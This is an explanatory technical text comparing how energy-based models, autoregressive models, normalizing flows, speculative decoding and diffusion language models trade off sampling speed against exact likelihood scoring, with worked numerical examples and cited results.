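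Contrastive divergence is an alternative that needs less computation. It starts each chain at a training example and runs it for only a few steps, often just one. In the two-well case, 90 percent of the chains start in the heavier well and 10 percent in the lighter one, and almost none cross. The chains then have the same proportions as the data even if the model splits its probability evenly, so training doesn't correct the split. Dai and Du point out that short chains also rarely visit wells far from the data, so training rarely removes those wells. Persistent contrastive divergence continues the chains from the previous training step, which lets them travel farther, but the chains lag behind the model as it changes.

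### Good images from chains that stop early

In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) trained deep energy models on images with chains of 100 Langevin steps started from noise. After training, chains of this length produced realistic flowers and faces. When the researchers ran the chains much longer, the images became oversaturated and their energies fell far below those of real photographs. The researchers found the same defect in every earlier model of this kind that they examined.

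These models have a gap of fidelity. Their energies put most of the probability on images that look nothing like the data, even though the truncated sampler produces good images. So we can't treat the energies as approximate log probabilities of natural images.

The mismatch arises because training depends only on where the chains stop. Nijkamp and colleagues found that training adjusted the steepness of the energy so that the chains travelled just far enough to turn noise into a realistic image, along nearly straight paths. Allowing more steps made each step proportionally shorter, so the chains explored no better. In two-dimensional tests, the short chains reproduced the true distribution, but the energy function defined a density that was much too concentrated.

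In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues call the result "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" and propose keeping the sampler and discarding the energy. They argue that the sampler is valid on its own because, when training converges, its samples match the data in the average values of certain image features. It can also reconstruct a given image from suitable starting noise, which a converged chain can't do because its output no longer depends on where it started.

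Matching feature averages is a weaker guarantee than matching the data's distribution, because many different distributions share the same averages. The truncated sampler's scores are also hard to compute, because the density of one output is an integral over every path that could have led to it.

Training an energy whose long chains also produce realistic images is possible but takes a lot of computation. In the *Anatomy* experiments, this took about 20,000 steps per update for chains starting from noise, or 500 for persistent chains, along with careful tuning of the noise.

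### Image quality in 2025 and 2026

Recent energy-based models produce much better images. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of generated and real images; lower is better. *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models* (2025) reports an FID of 6.57 on 32-by-32-pixel images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against 8.42 for the diffusion model DDPM++. Minimax training replaces the chain with a second network that learns to produce varied, low-energy samples. But Dai and Du warn that if this network doesn't keep up with changes in the energy function, training can stop improving the likelihood.

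In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) kept MCMC and reached an FID of 3.82 on 256-by-256 images. Their chains run in a compressed space of 32 × 32 × 4 numbers, and a separate decoder turns the result into an image. Two diffusion-type transformers of similar size scored 9.62 and 8.30. One that also learned from a pretrained vision network, as Lee and colleagues' model did, scored 5.90.

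All of these figures come from sampling without guidance, which pushes samples toward their class label and lowers the first diffusion model's FID from 9.62 to 2.27. The best fast generators are still well ahead. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 with a single step, and *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reports 1.11 with a few.

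Lee and colleagues describe their sampler as biased, and its settings suggest that the bias is large. The step size is 500, for which the Langevin formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 32. They use 0.05, which is about 630 times smaller. If the steps were small enough for the formula to hold, using so little noise would be equivalent to multiplying every energy by 400,000 before sampling, so the images can't be fair samples from the distribution exp(−E)/Z.

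The number of steps also has to be right:

| Sampling steps | FID (lower is better) | Precision: generated images that resemble real ones | Recall: variety of real images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 60 | 3.82 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 4.72 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Longer chains produce more typical images but less variety. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the energy is at fault, because noise this weak would make chains collect at local minima even if the energy were perfect.

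Sampling also accounts for most of the computation in training. Each training step takes about as much computation as running the network on an image 95 times, and the 40-step chain accounts for 80 of those runs. A diffusion training step takes the equivalent of about 3 runs. The energy-based model still used less computation in total, because it needed 50,000 training steps while the diffusion models needed millions.

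Lee and colleagues also tested the energies as scores by checking whether ImageNet photographs get lower energies than images from other collections. When one image of each kind was picked at random, the energies ranked the pair correctly about 72 percent of the time, averaged over four collections. Chance is 50 percent, and a score based on a diffusion model's denoising error reached 60 percent. The energies reached 90 percent on a collection of plants and animals but only 64 percent on a collection of places, where the diffusion model did slightly better. The energies are useful for comparisons but much less impressive than the images the model generates.

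### Training without samples

Score matching avoids chains during training by fitting the gradient of the log density, from which Z drops out. The gradient for the true data distribution is unknown, but integration by parts turns the mismatch into something we can compute from examples. In one dimension, the quantity to minimize is the average over the data of

½E′(x)² − E″(x)

The first term favors energies that are flat at the data points, and the second favors energies that curve upward there. Together they favor energies with minima at the data. For example, the energy kx²/2 describes a Gaussian distribution centered at zero. Its average loss is ½k²m − k, where m is the average of x² in the data. The loss is smallest at k = 1/m, which gives the Gaussian the correct variance, m.

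However, separated wells are a problem here too, because the gradient inside each well is the same whether the wells hold 0.9 and 0.1 of the probability or half each. Only the gradient near the barrier differs, and hardly any data lie there.

Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, compared score matching with maximum likelihood on a model with two wells, at −a and a, separated by a barrier of a²/8 energy units. One of the model's parameters shifts probability from one well to the other. With many examples, the variance of score matching is at least c × e^(a²/8) times that of maximum likelihood for some combination of the parameters, where c is a fixed constant. For a barrier of 12, the exponential factor is about 160,000, the same as the number of attempts needed to cross the barrier. With score matching, the barrier increases the amount of data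 needed instead of the computing time.

The barrier alone isn't enough to cause this loss. When Koehler and colleagues removed the extra parameter, score matching fitted the same two wells almost as well as maximum likelihood. They also prove that, for sufficiently smooth models, score matching is not much worse than maximum likelihood if Langevin dynamics mixes quickly. Adding noise to the data helps by filling in the region between the wells, and training at many noise levels leads to diffusion models.

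Noise-contrastive estimation trains the model as a classifier that distinguishes real data from samples of a known noise distribution. Suppose the noise falls equally often in each of the two wells, and there are as many noise samples as real ones. Real data then make up 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64 percent, of the samples in the heavier well and 17 percent of those in the lighter one. The odds that a sample is real are 1.8 in the heavier well and 0.2 in the lighter one, so a good classifier learns the 9-to-1 ratio without any chain crossing the barrier.

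One version of noise-contrastive estimation learns log Z, the log of the normalizing constant, as an extra parameter, which turns relative scores into full probabilities. Another version trains the model to pick the real object out of a group of noise samples, so Z cancels and stays unknown. Both need noise that resembles the data and covers all of it. If the data are photographs and the noise is random pixels, the classifier can tell them apart while learning very little about photographs.

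### Energies that are easy to learn and hard to sample

Even a perfectly learned energy may be impossible to sample efficiently. *Provable benefits of score matching* (2023) proves this for simple polynomials by building energies out of logical formulas. Each variable is a real number, with 1 standing for true and −1 for false. The requirement "x1 or x2 or not x3" becomes the term

(x1 − 1)²(x2 − 1)²(x3 + 1)²

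This term is 0 if the requirement holds and 64 if it fails. Adding (1 − xᵢ²)² for each variable penalizes values other than 1 and −1. The sum of all the terms is 0 only at assignments that satisfy the whole formula.

Multiplying the terms by large enough constants concentrates the distribution around these assignments. If the formula has a solution, the signs of at least half of all samples encode one, so a few draws would probably find a solution. An efficient sampler that worked for every such energy, even approximately, would therefore solve an NP-complete problem. No such sampler exists unless RP = NP, which would mean that efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Approximating log Z is hard for the same reason.

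Yet score matching can learn the coefficients of these polynomials efficiently, from a number of examples polynomial in the number of variables. This is consistent with Koehler and colleagues' result because their bad case needs a parameter that closely tracks the split between wells, and this family has no such parameter. Learning still requires examples, and only someone who already knew a hard formula's solutions could supply them.

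### Where MCMC and learned samplers each fail

Flows, diffusion models and autoregressive networks build each sample in stages rather than moving between wells as MCMC does. Ghio, Dandi and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Sampling with flows, diffusion and autoregressive neural networks*. They used spin glasses (physical models of many units with random interactions) and related problems of recovering a hidden signal from noisy measurements.

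At each stage, a diffusion model has to estimate the average of all the clean objects that could lie behind the current noisy one. At some noise levels, two very different estimates can compete, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. An efficient algorithm may then settle on the wrong estimate, and the sampler goes wrong from there. Filling in variables one at a time can fail in the same way. Ghio and colleagues located these failures and compared them with the known or predicted limits of MCMC:

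| Problem | Condition | MCMC | Staged samplers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-like models | High temperature | Efficient | Efficient |
| Glass-like models | Intermediate temperature | Efficient | Inefficient |
| Glass-like models | Low temperature | Inefficient | Inefficient |
| Signal recovery | Low noise | Efficient | Efficient |
| Signal recovery | Somewhat more noise | Inefficient | Efficient |

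The analysis assumes that the distribution is known and that the denoiser is as good as the best efficient algorithms, so a network trained on limited data could do worse. It also applies to very large systems with a particular random structure, and we can't tell from it which of these conditions a model of photographs or molecules would resemble.

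## Autoregressive models and normalizing flows: fast one way, slow the other

Autoregressive models and normalizing flows need neither the constant Z nor the Markov chains of energy-based models, but scoring often takes far more sequential steps than sampling, or vice versa.

A language model computes the probability of "the cat sat" as p(the) × p(cat | the) × p(sat | the cat). If the three factors are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.2, the text has probability 0.0001. To score it, a transformer reads all three words at once. A causal mask prevents each position from using anything to its right, so the model can compute all three factors in one pass through the network. To generate the text, it has to sample "cat" before it can compute the distribution of the next word.

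Scoring a text of 1,000 tokens takes one pass, and generating it takes 1,000. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a model that generates one value at a time needs 3,072 passes to produce the image but only one to score it.

Scoring and sampling take about the same total arithmetic if the model stores its intermediate results. Each sampling pass then processes only one new token, and *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that these small passes add up to roughly one full pass. Sampling is slower because each pass has to read the network's weights from memory, and processing a single token uses little of a chip built for thousands of parallel operations. If reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds, writing 1,000 tokens takes at least 20 seconds, while scoring them requires reading the weights only once. Serving many users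 together makes better use of the chip but doesn't shorten any one user's wait.

Training uses the fast direction. The model learns to predict each token of real text from the tokens before it. When generating text, it continues from its own earlier output instead, a mismatch that Tewari lists as exposure bias. The samples still follow the model's distribution exactly, but the model may predict badly after an odd beginning that was not in the training data.

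### The change-of-variables formula

Let x = g(z) be a flow's map from noise to data, and let f be its inverse. Suppose x and z are single numbers. A tiny interval of width h around z contains probability p_z(z) × h. The function g carries this interval to one of width |g′(z)| × h around x, and the probability inside stays the same:

p_x(x) × |g′(z)| × h = p_z(z) × h

Dividing both sides by the new width gives p_x(x) = p_z(z) / |g′(z)|. For example, if z is uniform between 0 and 1 and x = 2z, the density of x is 1/2 everywhere between 0 and 2. Because f reverses g, its slope at x is 1/g′(z), so we can also write p_x(x) = p_z(f(x)) × |f′(x)|.

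With D numbers, the interval becomes a tiny box. The factor by which f changes the box's volume is the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian, a D-by-D matrix that contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. In logarithms, the formula is

log p_x(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

Training maximizes this quantity over the data. The first term pulls the data toward the center of the noise distribution, and the second keeps f from squeezing all the data into one point. A flow usually has several layers, and their log determinants add up.

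Computing the determinant of an arbitrary D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations, or about 29 billion for a 3,072-value image. Most flows therefore use layers with triangular Jacobians, whose entries on one side of the diagonal are all zero. The determinant is then the product of the D diagonal entries. A layer's Jacobian is triangular if each output depends only on the inputs at or before its own position, as in an autoregressive model.

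### Masked, inverse and coupling layers

A masked autoregressive flow subtracts a shift μ from each value and divides by a scale σ, both of which a network computes from the preceding data values:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)) / σᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the layer leaves the first of three values unchanged. For each of the others, the shift is the sum of the values before it and the scale is 2. The data point (1, 3, 8) then becomes the noise (1, (3 − 1)/2, (8 − 4)/2) = (1, 1, 2). All the data values are available from the start, so the network can compute every shift and scale in one pass. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the density of (1, 3, 8) is the density of the noise (1, 1, 2) divided by 4.

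Sampling goes from (1, 1, 2) back to the data. The first value is 1. The second, 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, depends on the first, and the third, (1 + 3) + 2 × 2 = 8, depends on both, so we have to compute them in order. With D values, this takes D passes.

An inverse autoregressive flow computes its shifts and scales from the preceding noise values instead:

xᵢ = μᵢ(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) + σᵢ(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁) × zᵢ

With the same rule, the noise (1, 1, 2) now produces 1, 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 and (1 + 1) + 2 × 2 = 6. The program draws all the noise at the start, so it can compute the three values at once. But if someone else supplies the point (1, 3, 6), the flow has to recover the noise values one at a time, in order.

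However, *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) notes that an inverse flow can score its own samples in the same pass that generates them, because the noise that produced them is already known. This is enough for importance sampling, which scores only the model's own samples under the model.

The two types of flow also differ in which patterns they can model easily. *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Fibonacci series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. A model that is given the previous outputs only has to add the last two. An inverse flow is given only the noise, so it must reconstruct all the earlier terms to compute the next one.

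Coupling layers are fast in both directions. They split the values into two groups, copy the first group unchanged, and use it to compute the shifts and scales for the second. The inverse can compute the same shifts and scales from the unchanged group, so each direction takes one pass. The next layer swaps the groups or divides the values differently, so that every value eventually changes.

| Type of layer | Scoring a given object | Sampling | Scoring its own samples |
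|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoregressive | 1 pass | D passes | No further passes |
| Inverse autoregressive | D passes | 1 pass | No further passes |
| Coupling | 1 pass | 1 pass | No further passes |

A coupling layer can express fewer dependencies than an autoregressive one. In the three-value example, a layer that copies the first value can use it to shift the other two, but the third value's shift cannot depend on the second value. A flow needs many coupling layers to build up the dependencies that one autoregressive layer can express directly.

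In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this restriction worsens samples by comparing TarFlow, their transformer-based masked flow for images, with a coupling version that took similar compute to train. On 64-by-64 ImageNet, the masked flow had the better FID, 25.3 against 50.3 without guidance and 5.7 against 20.4 with it. Continuous flows replace the layers with a differential equation, which allows much less constrained networks, but likelihoods are then slow to compute or noisy.

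### WaveNet and its faster student

WaveNet, which DeepMind introduced in 2016, is an autoregressive model of raw sound. The version in *Parallel WaveNet* represented each second of speech as 24,000 values. It could score a recording in one pass, but on a single graphics processor it generated only 172 values per second. One second of speech therefore took about 140 seconds to generate, far too slow for a voice assistant.

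Their solution was to train an inverse autoregressive flow, the student, to imitate a finished WaveNet, the teacher. Training the student directly on recordings would have been impractical because an inverse flow scores outside data slowly. They instead minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher, which is the average over the student's own samples of

log p_student(x) − log p_teacher(x)

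Each training step uses only fast operations:

1. The student turns random noise into a stretch of sound, in parallel.
2. The student's density for that sound follows from the noise and the scales that it has just used.
3. The teacher scores the sound in one pass.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the student to reduce the difference between the two log densities.

The student generated more than 500,000 values per second, about 2,900 times as fast as the teacher and more than 20 times as fast as real time. Listeners rated both models 4.41 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.19 for a system that joined recorded fragments of speech. Google used the student in its Assistant for English and Japanese.

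A simpler distillation objective would make the student's samples as probable as possible under the teacher, without the term for the student's own density. Van den Oord and colleagues report that this produces almost complete silence. They use white noise to explain why, with each value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The single most probable waveform is 0 at every moment. Its density is about e^12,000 times that of a typical second of hiss, yet a sampler would practically never produce it, because so many more waveforms are hiss. The term for the student's density prevents the silence by penalizing a student that concentrates on too few waveforms.

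Even the full divergence penalizes omissions only lightly. Suppose the teacher gives probability 1/2 to each of two ways of reading a sentence, and the student learns only one of them, perfectly. The student's density is then twice the teacher's on everything it produces, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A student that sometimes produced sounds with almost no probability under the teacher would have a much larger loss.

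Minimizing the divergence alone didn't produce natural speech, because quiet audio could achieve a low divergence and the student could drift into whispering. Van den Oord and colleagues added a loss that matched the average power in each frequency band to that of human speech. With this loss, listeners preferred the student in 60 percent of comparisons with the recorded-fragment system, and preferred the recorded-fragment system in 15 percent. Adding a further loss based on a speech-sound classifier changed these figures to 66 and 10 percent. Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019), in *Probability density distillation with generative adversarial networks for high-quality parallel waveform generation*, also found that quality suffered without additional losses, and used a GAN-style critic instead.

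These additions pull the student away from the teacher's distribution, so the student samples from a different distribution than the one the teacher uses for scoring. Listeners rated the two equally, but their ratings measure how good the samples sound, not how often each model produces each kind of sound. Both models can score the student's samples, so importance weights could in principle correct an average computed from them, but small mismatches over 24,000 values per second would leave almost no effective samples.

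### Transformer flows for images

Flows became less popular around 2021 and 2022 because diffusion models and transformers produced better pictures, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). TarFlow revived interest in them. It divides an image into patches and passes them through a stack of masked autoregressive layers, called blocks, each with its own causal transformer. Successive blocks process the patches in opposite orders.

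The alternating order is essential. With a single block, each patch has a plain Gaussian distribution given the patches before it, and Zhai and colleagues found that the resulting images were no better than random guesses. *STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why more blocks help. A second block in the opposite order turns most of these Gaussians into mixtures of infinitely many Gaussians, which can approximate any continuous distribution. The paper proves that flows with three or more alternating blocks can approximate any continuous density, though the theorem doesn't specify how large the networks must be.

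TarFlow set a record for likelihood on 64-by-64 ImageNet images, at 2.99 bits per dimension, which is the average number of bits an ideal compressor based on the model would use for each color value. Flow++, an earlier coupling flow, scored 3.69. An image of this size has 12,288 color values, so a compressor based on TarFlow would use about 8,600 fewer bits per image than one based on Flow++.

The models with the best likelihoods and the best samples were not the same, however. Pixel brightness comes in discrete steps, so the likelihood model was trained on images with a tiny amount of uniform noise to make the values continuous. When Zhai and colleagues tried to generate images after training with this noise, numerical errors ruined the output. For generation, they trained with stronger Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. The flow then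 produces a slightly noisy image y, which a final step cleans up using the gradient of the model's own log density:

x = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

With this step and guidance, TarFlow reached an FID of 2.66, compared with 1.55 for the diffusion model EDM. But the flow's exact likelihood applies to the noisy image. Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flow Maps* that the change-of-variables formula doesn't cover the cleaning step, so the finished image has no exact likelihood.

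STARFlow made flows practical for larger images by modeling a compressed version of each image, with 32 by 32 positions instead of 256 by 256 pixels. It puts most of its layers in one deep block and adds a few shallow blocks. Gu and colleagues reported an FID of 2.40 on 256-by-256 ImageNet images, against 5.56 for a TarFlow of similar size that worked directly on pixels. They also trained a 3.8-billion-parameter version to generate images from text. The flow assigns likelihoods to the compressed, noisy codes, and a separate decoder turns them into images.

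Ruscio and colleagues tried to recover exact likelihoods for clean images. Removing the noise from training worsened an improved TarFlow's FID on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, from 6.55 to 40.83. They instead trained one flow to map pure noise to images at many noise levels, including none. This version scored 6.26 and kept its exact likelihoods. Another version, trained to follow the path from noise to data point by point, produced better images, but rounding errors tended to keep the computer from inverting it accurately.

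### Faster sampling from flows

A typical TarFlow has eight blocks. If it divides an image into 256 patches, sampling takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 steps in sequence, while scoring takes one pass through the eight blocks. With 1,024 patches, sampling takes 8,192 steps. *Accelerate TarFlow Sampling with GS-Jacobi Iteration* (Liu and Qin, 2025) reports that sampling 100 images of 128 by 128 pixels took 213 seconds on one graphics processor.

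They reduced this time with Jacobi iteration, which guesses all the values at once, then repeatedly corrects them in parallel. To turn the noise (1, 1, 2) into data in the masked-flow example, we can start with the guess (1, 0, 0), since we know the first value is 1. Recomputing every shift from this guess gives (1, 1 + 2, (1 + 0) + 4) = (1, 3, 5). The next round uses the corrected second value and gives (1, 3, 8), the exact answer.

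Each round makes at least one more value correct, so T values never need more than T − 1 rounds. This saves nothing with three values, but neighboring patches of an image are so closely related that most blocks come close to the answer in far fewer rounds. Liu and Qin found that one or two blocks in each model were much slower, needing 50 to 150 rounds. They split those blocks into segments and solved the segments in order. Sampling became 2.5 to 5.3 times as fast on four models without worsening FID. For the 128-by-128 model, sampling time fell from 213 seconds to about 47.

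*Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that speeds up sampling by up to 4.7 times. It keeps the slow procedure for the block that starts from pure noise, where each patch depends heavily on its neighbors, and uses parallel rounds for most of the rest. Neither method requires retraining. If the rounds continue until the values stop changing, they produce the same image as the serial method, so the scores still apply.

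Lu and colleagues obtained a much larger speed-up by giving up the exact inverse. Their method, BiFlow, first trains a TarFlow-type model to turn images into noise. It then trains a second network to turn the noise back into images in one pass, using the first model's intermediate results as a guide. The second network doesn't have to be invertible or work in any particular order.

| Time per 256-by-256 image, without the decoder | Exact inverse | BiFlow | Speed-up |
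|---|---|---|---|
| Eight TPU cores (Google's AI chips) | 65 ms | 0.29 ms | 224 times |
| One graphics processor | 129 ms | 2.15 ms | 60 times |

The decoder that turns the compressed code into pixels adds 1.3 milliseconds on the TPU cores and 2.7 on the graphics processor, which reduces the overall speed-ups to 42 and 27 times. BiFlow's FID was 2.39, compared with 6.83 for the exact inverse of a similar-sized flow.

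Most of that improvement came from an extra training loss that compares images using features from pretrained vision networks. Without it, BiFlow scored 6.79, about the same as the exact inverse. FID also compares images using a vision network's features, so it may overstate how much better the pictures look. BiFlow also loses the main advantage of a flow, because its one-pass network only approximates the inverse and the first model's likelihoods no longer describe the images it generates.

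Flows can generate good samples quickly in one pass, but so far mostly by giving up exact scores. *Few-Step Boltzmann Generators via Scalable Likelihood Flow Maps* (OuYang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformer flows for molecules still face the same tradeoff between fast sampling and fast likelihoods.

### Speculative decoding

For text, there is a way to use fast scoring to speed up sampling without changing the distribution at all. In speculative decoding, a small draft model writes a few tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. Let q(x) be the draft model's probability for the next token x, and p(x) the target model's. Each round works as follows:

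1. The draft model writes several tokens, one after another.
2. The target model scores all of them in parallel.
3. Going from left to right, the algorithm accepts each token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).
5. If there is no rejection, it draws one extra token from the target model, whose distribution for the next position is already available from the same pass.

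Suppose the next word has to be "sun", "cloud" or "rain":

| | Sun | Cloud | Rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Draft probability q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance of accepting the word if drafted | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | |
| Probability of drafting and accepting it | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of drawing it as a replacement | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

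The draft model produces "cloud" and "rain" too often, so the algorithm rejects some of their occurrences. It replaces each rejected word with "sun", the only word the draft model produces too rarely. Adding the last two rows gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, exactly the target's probabilities.

The general proof, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), follows the same steps. The probability of drafting and accepting x is q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Let β be the sum of these probabilities over all tokens. A rejection then happens with probability 1 − β. The replacement probabilities max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which equal p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), also add up to 1 − β before normalization, so the two factors cancel. The total probability of producing x is

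min(p(x), q(x)) + [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] = p(x)

Each token therefore has the correct distribution given the text before it, so the whole text has the correct distribution too. This holds even if the draft model is terrible, but nearly all its tokens would then be rejected, which would save little time.

The acceptance rate β is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 80 percent in the example. Ordinary rejection sampling would accept a token with probability p(x)/(M q(x)), where M is the largest ratio of p to q. M is 1.5 in the example, so it would accept only 67 percent of tokens. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) proves that no method in a broad class of rejection-based algorithms can preserve the target distribution with fewer expected rejections than speculative decoding.

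Suppose the draft model writes four tokens per round, and each has an 80 percent chance of acceptance if all the earlier ones were accepted. The first token survives with probability 0.8, the second with probability 0.8² = 0.64, the third with 0.512 and the fourth with 0.4096. Every round also yields one token from the target model, either a replacement or an extra. The formula in *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per round:

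1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096 ≈ 3.36

A text of 1,000 tokens then needs about 300 passes of the large model instead of 1,000. Longer drafts bring diminishing returns, because rejecting one token means discarding every drafted token after it. At 80 percent acceptance, even an endless draft would average only five tokens per round.

The speed-up is smaller than 3.36 because drafting also takes time. If a pass of the draft model takes a tenth as long as a pass of the target model, each round takes 1.4 times as long as a target-model pass, and the speed-up is 3.36/1.4 = 2.4. This agrees with the measured speed-ups of 2 to 2.5 times that *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* cites. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, for a company serving many users, 80 percent acceptance raises the throughput of Meta's Llama 3 70B by 66 percent and doubles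 that of the larger Llama 3.1 405B, at the same cost per token.

The speedup also varies with the text, because the two models may agree on nearly every token of a routine passage but on few tokens of an unusual one. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports that some uses consistently gain less speed than others. Newer systems such as *SpecDiff-2* (2025) draft faster by using a diffusion model to propose a whole block of tokens in parallel, with the same acceptance rule.

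Parallel WaveNet and speculative decoding both combine a fast sampler with a model that scores quickly but samples slowly. Parallel WaveNet uses the slow model's scores only during training, so the fast sampler runs thousands of times faster than the slow model but may not match its distribution. Speculative decoding uses the slow model to check every token during sampling, which keeps the distribution exact but limits the speed-up to a small factor.

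## Diffusion language models and hidden reasoning: text generated but not scored

Autoregressive models can score any text in one pass because they always generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model has no fixed order. It starts with a row of blanks, and in each pass the network predicts a token for every blank. The sampler keeps a few predictions, usually the most confident ones, and turns the rest back into blanks for the next pass.

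Keeping several tokens per pass makes generation faster. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an open model with 100 billion parameters and a commercial one, Mercury, with reported speeds up to ten times those of autoregressive models. It adds that text quality is still lower than that of the best autoregressive models.

Suppose such a model has two blanks to fill, and we want the probability that it writes "New York". While both are blank, it gives "New" a probability of 0.1 in the first position and "York" 0.05 in the second. If it fills in "New" first, it then gives "York" a probability of 0.6. If it fills in "York" first, it then gives "New" 0.8.

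| Order of writing | Calculation | Probability of "New York" |
|---|---|---|
| "New" first | 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.06 |
| "York" first | 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Both in one pass | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |

If the sampler fills one blank at a time and picks the order with a coin flip, the probability is the average of the first two rows, 0.05. Twenty tokens can be filled in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and each order needs its own passes through the network because the order determines which words are in the input. The first two rows should be equal under the rules of probability. They differ because the network learns a separate prediction for each pattern of blanks, and nothing forces these predictions to be consistent.

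Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before an answer, have a similar problem. Most are autoregressive, so scoring a particular chain together with its answer takes one pass. But the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every chain that could lead to it. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes this sum from the probability of the answer directly after the question, which is easy to compute but describes a model that answers without reasoning.

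### The lower bound and its error

Let y be the text we want to score and z the hidden variable, which is either a randomly chosen order of writing or a chain of thought. Both cases then have the form

p(y) = Σ p(z) p(y | z)

with the sum running over all z. These are latent-variable models, the family that gives up efficient scoring in the comparison by Lin and colleagues.

We can estimate p(y) by sampling a few values of z and averaging p(y | z). Training usually needs log p(y), however, and the log of a noisy estimate is too low on average. The standard substitute is a lower bound. For any distribution q(z) that covers the relevant values of z,

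log p(y) = log Σ q(z) × [p(z) p(y | z) / q(z)] ≥ Σ q(z) × log [p(z) p(y | z) / q(z)]

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downward, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. If q is the model's own distribution p(z), the bound is the average of log p(y | z).

Suppose a model writes one of two chains of thought, each half the time. The correct answer has probability 0.9 after the first chain and 0.001 after the second, so its true probability is the average, 0.45. The bound instead averages the natural logarithms, which gives (−0.105 − 6.908)/2 = −3.51. This implies a probability of e^(−3.51), or 0.03, which is too low by a factor of 15.

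Tewari shows that the error in the bound on log p(y) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q(z) to p(z | y), the distribution of chains among the cases that ended in y. In the example, 99.9 percent of the correct answers come from the first chain, but q gives that chain only half the weight. The bound would be exact if q(z) equaled p(z | y), but finding that distribution requires knowing which chains lead to the answer. *RLP* (2025) proves that when q is the model's own distribution, the bound is exact only if the prediction is the same after every thought, meaning that the reasoning makes no difference.

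Averaging the probabilities over several chains before taking the log reduces the error. In the example, using two chains per estimate raises the implied probability from 0.03 to 0.12 on average, and using eight raises it to 0.41. This works less well if only one chain in a thousand leads to the answer, because a group of eight will rarely include that chain.

For masked diffusion models, the bound averages log probabilities over random orders of writing the tokens. For "New York" it implies √(0.06 × 0.04) = 0.049, close to the true 0.05. Estimating the bound is harder. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to pick a random fraction t, mask each token with probability t, add up the log probabilities of the masked tokens, and divide by t. A common variant picks the number of masked tokens first. For "New York", this variant masks both words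 half the time and gets 0.005. Otherwise it masks one word and doubles its log probability, which gives 0.8² = 0.64 or 0.6² = 0.36. The logs of these estimates average to the correct bound, but each estimate is far off.

### Exact scores when the order follows a rule

The sum over orders disappears if the sampler chooses its next position by a fixed rule, such as "fill the blank with the most confident prediction". *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way* (2022) noted that a deterministic order leaves no gap between the bound and the true value. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, apply this to the rules that large diffusion models use. To score a text, their program replays the generation:

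1. Start with all blanks and run the network.
2. Let the rule choose which blanks to fill.
3. Record the probabilities of the true tokens there, and put those tokens in.
4. Repeat until no blanks remain, then add up the log probabilities.

Any other order would break the rule at some step, so it has probability zero. If the rule fills the first blank of "New York" first, the probability is exactly 0.06. This removes the intractable sum, but scoring takes as many passes as generating, so it needs more compute than scoring with an autoregressive model.

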